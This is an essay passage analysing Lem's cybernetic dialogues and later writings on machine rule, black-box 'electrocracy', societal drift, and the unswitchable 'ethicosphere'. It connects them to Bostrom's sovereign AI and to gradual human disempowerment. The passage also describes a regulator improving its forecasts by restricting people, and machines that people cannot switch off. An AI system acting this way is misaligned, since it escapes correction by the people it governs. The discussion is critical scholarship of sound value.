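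Philonous describes democracy as a form of feedback that connects all citizens and gives each some influence over what happens to society. He thinks a true democracy would also let its citizens approve a change of the whole system. By that standard, they would have to be able to replace a governing machine, not just complain to it. He discusses democracy shortly after the machine, but never connects the two. Nor is his rejection of the machine a defence of parliaments, since he has little respect for political parties and warns that a majority without adequate knowledge can ruin a country as thoroughly as a despot can.

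Readers today would also ask whether a person could appeal against the machine's decisions, who would answer for its mistakes, and who would control the people who programmed it. Wiener had come close to the last question in 1950. It does not come up in Dialogue VII, where the machine appears to have no owners.

### Electrocracy, drift and the ethicosphere

Lem returned to the subject in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), his treatise on the future of technology. In a chapter on "intellectronics", his word for the technology of artificial thinking, he observes that in the past everyone who used a hammer or a bow understood how it worked. In an industrial society no single person understands every device, but somebody understands each one. Cybernetics, however, could produce regulators that nobody understands. Engineers call such a device a *black box*, meaning that they know what goes in and what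 comes out but not what happens inside. A black box might run a factory or a transport system, or regulate a society.

Lem calls rule by such regulators *electrocracy*. He warns that even a regulator that is not tyrannical, if its task is to keep society in balance, could do so by means that citizens would have rejected had they known about them. This objection is stronger than the one in Dialogue VII because it applies to a machine that does its job. It also bears on the worry that Philonous left unanswered in Dialogue VI, since people cannot correct a policy that they cannot recognise as one.

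In "Lost Illusions", another of the essays written for the second edition of *Dialogues*, Lem dismisses the idea of a computer revolt because computers depend on people for everything. A computer placed in an arbitrary environment will fail where a bacterium survives. He sees only two ways computers could come to rule. In the first, people deliberately build a governing machine, and Lem finds the moral problem obvious because human beings made the decision. He concludes this too quickly, since a few people might make the decision for everyone else, as Wiener had feared.

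The other way interests Lem more. Governments connect more and more computers and data banks, until the network covers a continent and finally the planet. Each addition brings a clear benefit, but people and computers together now form a system with tendencies that nobody planned, and it may drift in a direction that harms civilisation. Lem considers this worse than a coup because there is no plan for people to see through, as there is when someone seizes power.

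Lem argues that any further system set up to watch for drift would need its own supervisor, and so on without end, because no system can completely describe or control itself. He compares the resulting hierarchy to the ranks of angels. In Dialogue VI, Philonous had avoided a similar regress by letting the machines check one another. That works for a breakdown, which one machine can detect in another, but it does not help if every part works properly and the whole is going the wrong way. Still, Lem's argument rules out only perfect supervision. A thermostat controls a room without a complete description of it, and an imperfect supervisor may notice drift in time.

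Lem's novel *Wizja lokalna* (1982) imagines a gentler form of machine rule. In the country of Luzania, tiny machines spread throughout the environment form an "ethicosphere" that makes it physically impossible for people to hurt one another. It gives no orders and has no ambition to rule. But the people it protects cannot switch it off. Many of them feel trapped, and some look for ways to get around it.

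Present-day writers on AI discuss similar arrangements under other names. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "sovereign" for an AI with an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range aims in the world. Dubarle's machine resembles this, while the ethicosphere is closer to a guardian AI, which would have standing authority only to prevent certain harms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a drift similar to Lem's, arguing that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. It adds a cause missing from Lem's essay, which is that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and as AI replaces both, workers and voters lose much of their ability to correct those institutions.

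## The society Lem wanted to design

After rejecting both the overloaded centre and the electronic ruler, Philonous spends a good part of Dialogue VII outlining what he calls the ideal system. He also lists many things he does not yet know.

### The outline in Dialogue VII

Hylas begins by proposing that everyone should be free up to the point where their freedom limits someone else's. Everyone should also be able to develop their talents and have their needs met as fully as possible, whatever their birth, race or nationality. Philonous agrees but thinks Hylas has forgotten how much people depend on one another. In work, science, friendship and love, one person's abilities make up for what another lacks. Philonous expects this complementarity to hold society together and individual freedom to let society develop, so he wants as much of both as possible.

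Most of Lem's changes concern feedback. He wants production to regulate itself through short loops between supply and demand, as it does in a market, so that people serve society's needs by following their own interests. He would also feed results back into the plan, so that when something unexpected happens, officials revise the plan instead of hiding the news. He wants society to reward honesty and initiative openly, because he thinks such traits spread where they are rewarded. The centre would keep a general development plan, but only as a framework, and individuals would decide what to invent, study or paint.

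The short loop between supply and demand is the weakest part of the outline. Philonous puts the means of production under public ownership but never says what would replace prices and the fear of bankruptcy.

Hylas points out that this is a hypothesis and not yet a model, and Philonous admits that he has defined no measurable quantities. He would leave the outline to practitioners of *cybernetic sociology*, the science of society that he hopes will grow out of information theory and the study of feedback. They would work out whether such a society could exist, whether it would start to oscillate and whether its members would gradually lose their freedom. They might find that it would remain stable for a century and then decline. But Philonous says the science does not really exist yet. It lacks the mathematical tools that a general theory of information should provide and enough observations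 to generalise from.

Until it exists, people can only experiment. Aircraft designers who understood aerodynamics were still surprised by vibrations in the finished machine, and Philonous expects similar surprises from a society. A country would have to live under a new design for at least ten years before anyone could tell its lasting faults from temporary problems. If the design failed, the country should abandon it rather than maintain it by force. Hylas is appalled that millions of people would become guinea pigs, and Philonous does not deny that they would.

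Perhaps the greatest danger, in Lem's view, is a society that reaches a dead end. He imagines one that is stable and productive and shares its goods fairly, but where custom makes everyone think and act alike. The harm is hard to notice because nobody is visibly forced to conform. A regulator that measured only output and stability would count this society as a success.

### Freedom makes prediction harder

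Dialogue VII treats people as if they were all the same, and Dialogue VIII drops that assumption. Hylas complains about human stupidity and suggests that biologists should one day breed it out. Philonous replies that ranking people by intelligence would merely replace ranking them by birth, wealth or race, and could end in extermination camps. He doesn't fully justify his trust in intelligence tests, but he wants them used only to guide people towards suitable work. He says a society has to find a place for everyone, unlike an American company, which can use a test to pick the best applicants and forget the rest.

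Human variety also makes a society hard to govern. In Majewski's translation, Philonous says that all force and prohibition serve one aim, "turning a non-linear system into a linear" one. By a linear system he means one whose rules stay the same, so that its future can be calculated. Rulers get closer to this by prescribing behaviour, which leaves each person fewer choices. People with more choices disagree, change their minds and organise against one another, which makes their society harder to predict and to hold together.

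A simple count, which is not Lem's, shows how quickly the difficulty grows. If ten people each choose between two actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If each chooses among four, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. When all combinations are equally likely, a regulator needs 10 bits of information to know which combination occurred in the first case and 20 bits in the second.

When a regulator cannot keep up, its builders can increase its capacity, or it can restrict what people are allowed to do. Restricting people is often quicker, and it makes the regulator's forecasts more accurate. If officials judge a regulator by its forecasts, restrictions will improve its score, whether it is a ministry or a machine. A powerful machine could handle far more variety than a ministry, but greater capacity does not solve the problem that free people also think of things to do that nobody anticipated.

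Philonous looks for a middle way between anarchy and uniformity, and draws a graph borrowed from physical chemistry. One axis shows how free people are. The other shows their "psychic temperature", meaning how inclined they are to act on their own whatever the law or custom. Tyranny, democracy and anarchy occupy regions of the graph, as ice, water and steam do in the original. Tyranny and anarchy each have a region where nothing else is possible, but democracy does not, so it can always turn into one of the others. Philonous thinks it is generally easier to turn a democracy into a tyranny than the reverse.

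Lem admits that the graph cannot predict anything, because it ignores a society's past. After a long tyranny, people may behave like an animal that keeps pacing the same few steps even when its cage is open.

### Politicians as untrained healers

If the ideal system can also decay, it needs protection. Hylas objects that this would mean banning political activity, as a tyrant does. Philonous answers that the protection should come from self-regulation instead of force. For example, if one person has authority over another in one field, the second should have authority over the first in a different field, so that no group dominates every field.

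Lem then goes much further and says that once people can design a society scientifically, there will be no room for competing parties, just as nobody would build a nuclear reactor from the rival programmes of improvising physicists. He compares politicians to healers who treat social illnesses with no theory and, at best, some practical experience. He doesn't think scientists would be imposing anything, any more than an astronomer does by stating the distance to the sun.

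Hylas gives in too easily. Philonous himself says that nobody can prove a society's norms, so a trained sociologist has no better right than a politician to choose them. The examples of the sun and the reactor are different, because the distance to the sun has one correct value and everyone agrees that a reactor should not explode. When people disagree about norms, elections between parties are one way to settle the matter.

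Hylas's last objection comes from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. Its narrator says that if science ever tabulated all human desires, people would deliberately choose something harmful, or even go mad, to prove that they are not piano keys. Philonous agrees, and says a theory could allow for this by predicting that rebels will keep appearing, without predicting who they will be or what they will do. This answers the mathematical difficulty but does little to ease Hylas's discomfort at living in a society that somebody else has calculated.

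Near the end, Philonous warns that the people who manage the link between government and economy tend to keep that power for themselves. But he insists that "people will build a better world" despite every failure and tragic mistake, and says he would rather be dead than give up that faith.

### A criticism of socialism or a plan for a better one

Butko reads the book as a bold attack on centralised autocracies, whether fascist or communist, and finds its humanism clearest at the end of Dialogue VIII. Hiroo Yamagata, who translated the book into Japanese, is alarmed by the same pages. His commentary of May 2026 calls Lem a hard-line socialist and nearly a fascist, who objected to the socialism of the 1950s only because it was crude. Yamagata connects Lem's design with the socialist calculation debate, in which economists such as Oskar Lange argued that planners could compute what a market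 discovers through prices.

Yamagata has a point about force. When Hylas asks whether anyone could build the new system without it, Philonous says no, and he accepts limits on individual freedom while the system is being built. Butko's praise leaves this out. But Yamagata exaggerates when he says Lem calls for the old guard to be killed, since Philonous speaks of overcoming their resistance. Yamagata also says the design makes clever people leaders and stupid people cogs, though Philonous forbids using tests to rank anyone and credits people of average ability with holding society together.

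The plan itself has a more serious problem. Philonous would allow force at the start and end it once the system works, yet earlier in the same dialogue he explains how an apparatus built against enemies gradually turns on friends. As a safeguard, he wants sociologists to work out how much uniformity the project really needs and stop it from spreading further. Since their science does not exist yet, the founders would have the apparatus without the safeguard.

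It is also unclear how long Lem stood by the plan. Yamagata points out that he refused to reissue some of his early fiction but let *Dialogues* appear again unchanged. This is weak evidence, because Lem also left in predictions he knew were false. There is stronger evidence in "Applied Cybernetics", which was new in the second edition. There Lem compares the basic assumptions of socialism to the laws of flight, which stay the same while the aircraft change. A censor would have liked the comparison, but it agrees with what Philonous says throughout. Lem's views did change later. Majewski finds his last newspaper columns full of bitterness about human vices, which Lem had come to think incurable.

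Majewski also suggests reading the last two dialogues as a "metautopia", an inquiry into what would make any scientifically organised society possible. This fits the passages about comparing and testing structures, but Philonous has settled on public ownership before the testing begins. In a late note on his website, Lem says he had been interested in what he could invent, not in what was feasible. But his example there is resurrection from atoms, and Philonous plainly wants somebody to try the social experiments. The last two dialogues are best read as a criticism of socialism by someone who wanted a better version of it.

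### Could there be a science of society?

The whole plan depends on cybernetic sociology, and Wiener had doubted that such a science was possible because studying a society can change it. An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the market, so the social scientist may be measuring an effect of the study. Astronomers don't have this problem, since looking at a star does not change it.

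Philonous partly concedes this, saying that the designer of a society, unlike the designer of a machine, can never stand outside the thing he is building. On Lem's behalf, one can answer that feedback does not require an outside position, since a helmsman can correct the course of the boat he is standing on.

Wiener's other objection, that social statistics cover only short periods and are gathered under changing conditions, is harder to answer. A ten-year experiment on a country yields one result, and the people have changed by the end of it. Philonous suggests keeping the structure constant while varying the people, and then keeping the people constant while varying the structure. But he also holds that a social structure shapes the people who live in it, so nobody could carry out the second step.

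Majewski objects that cybernetics described the social world in new terms without explaining it. He calls the original *Dialogues* "a fortress built for a lost army", since the discipline that was supposed to use it faded away. His objection is right about the graph of tyranny and democracy, because nobody knows how to measure psychic temperature, and Philonous admits that his conclusions only generalise familiar facts of history. The account of delay does more than rename things. Lem did not test what it implies about late corrections and lifted coercion, but an economist or historian could find evidence against it.

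### What Lem took back

In the preface of August 1971, Lem calls the book a testimony to "the almost limitless cognitive optimism" (Penguin Random House's translation) that cybernetics had inspired. He recalls that people expected cybernetics to unite the sciences and the humanities and cure scholars of overspecialisation. It did neither, though computers had unexpectedly become indispensable for managing the world economy. He thinks every scientific revolution produces such hopes because people imagine that knowledge will now grow in a straight line. He also thinks the disappointment afterwards is usually mistaken. He does not withdraw the social argument, and says the second part of the book has aged less than the first.

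In "Lost Illusions", Lem tries to explain why cybernetics had failed to produce thinking machines by 1971. He finds the same gap in Ashby's plan for amplifying intelligence, the linguist Noam Chomsky's generative grammar and his own idea of breeding information. Each describes how to generate a huge variety of candidates but leaves someone else to pick out the good ones. Evolution both generates and selects, but its selection takes millions of years. The criticism also fits Dialogue VII, though Lem does not apply it there. Philonous can imagine thousands of possible societies, but his only reliable way to select one is to try it out on a real country.

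Lem had already raised a deeper doubt in "The Ethics of Technology and the Technology of Ethics", a paper for a conference in December 1966. He warns that imposing improvements by force can set off an "axiological implosion", a collapse of the system of values. Life then becomes, in Majewski's English, "very easy, but not really worth it". Lem reasons that things have value partly because people rank their goals and find some harder to reach than others. If technology satisfies every wish at once, that order disappears. His examples include drugs and the general ease of life in rich countries.

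Hylas had come close to this in Dialogue VIII, when he said automation would one day meet every need and no theory could tell what people would live for afterwards. Philonous treated it as a problem for later theorists. By 1966 Lem saw a danger in the improvement itself. The ideal system of Dialogue VII was supposed to satisfy human needs as fully as possible, and on this later view doing so could cause harm. Lem still wondered whether an advanced civilisation might guide its ethics by setting a few basic conditions instead of using repression, but he saw very little scope for this.
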